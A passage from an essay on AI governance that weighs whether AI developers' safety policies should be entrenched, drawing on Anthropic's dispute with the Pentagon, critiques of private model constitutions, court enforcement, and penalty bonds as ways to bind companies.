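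An entrenched rule might have helped Amodei in the negotiation. As Schelling's bargaining theory suggests, a chief executive who needs the trustees' consent can truthfully say he has no power to give in. But the Pentagon could have blacklisted the company anyway, and a private charter does not protect a company from a lawful order under the Defense Production Act. The rule would also have left the company fewer ways to settle. Protection from such pressure has to come from courts and legislation, and from having enough other customers to survive the loss of one.

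### Nobody elected the founders

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also about who should decide how Claude is used. An elected government wanted to use it for anything lawful, and the managers of a private company refused. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports Amodei's answer that the military should make operational decisions and that Anthropic's exceptions concern only broad areas of use. A supplier can usually decline to sell for a purpose it objects to, and the government can buy elsewhere, but this defence weakens as the number of suppliers falls.

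Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) make a more general objection to private constitutions in *The Code Is Not the Law*. They discuss what Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, a document describing the values and character the company wants its model to have. In a state, different people write the laws, enforce them and interpret them, whereas Anthropic does all three and can revise the document whenever it likes. It can also make exceptions. A spokesperson acknowledged that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution.

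Making such a document harder to amend would prevent some of the revisions that Klaassen and Schroeder complain about, but it would not make the document more legitimate. It would extend the founders' influence over people who never chose them, perhaps long after the founders had left. This objection resembles Jefferson's complaint about rule by the dead, except that these founders never answered to voters. It applies most strongly to eternity clauses and self-selecting trustees.

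The usual reply is that a chief executive who isn't bound by an entrenched safety policy is no more accountable. Without entrenchment, managers can rewrite the policy at any time, and the public didn't elect them either. Shareholders can replace them in some companies, but most of the people at risk own no shares.

This reply works well for a rule that limits what the company may do to others. If a developer can't release a model without an outside review, the public loses little but time, and a legislature can still impose stricter rules. The reply is much weaker for a rule that gives founders lasting influence over what other people may do or read, such as a permanent list of political views that a model must avoid. A private core should therefore contain only limits on the company itself and should give way to valid law.

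A company can also give outsiders some say. German law gives employees' representatives half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, and a legislature could similarly reserve seats for members chosen by a public body. A developer could consult the public without a law. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. A similar group could comment on changes to the core of a safety policy, but it would add only a little legitimacy if the company selected its members and could ignore them.

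Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this leaves the judgement to the people whose accountability is in question. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why the company would recognise when that point had come and then act on it.

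### Why a company can be easier to bind

Levinson's question has a simpler answer for a company than for a government. A court that orders a company to halt a release can fine it for disobeying and jail its executives for contempt, and the state's officers will usually carry out the order. The company has no police and can't dismiss the judges. OpenAI's staff defeated the board in November 2023 by threatening to leave, but they could not have defeated a court injunction that way.

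A company can also accept closer inspection than a state can. Government supervisors work inside some large banks, and Amodei cites them as a precedent for embedded evaluators. No parliament would let outsiders sit in on its private discussions and publish what they found. Trade secrets make full access awkward for AI developers, as thezvi notes, but a contract or law could specify the access in detail.

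A parliament can often repeal its own promises, but a company generally can't repeal a contract with someone else. A company can therefore use a contract to put a price on loosening a policy. For example, the Italian electricity company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed a carbon emissions target. It missed its 2023 target and had to pay the higher rate.

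An AI developer could sell bonds that paid more interest if it loosened its minimum safeguards without its trustees' consent. The penalty would have to be much larger than Enel's, because a quarter of a percentage point on $10 billion of debt costs only $25 million a year. Anthropic earned that much in a little over three hours in the third quarter of 2026. Owing the penalty to bondholders would help, because they would gain from enforcing it and the developer would find it much harder to buy a release from thousands of them than from the single third party in Schelling's example.
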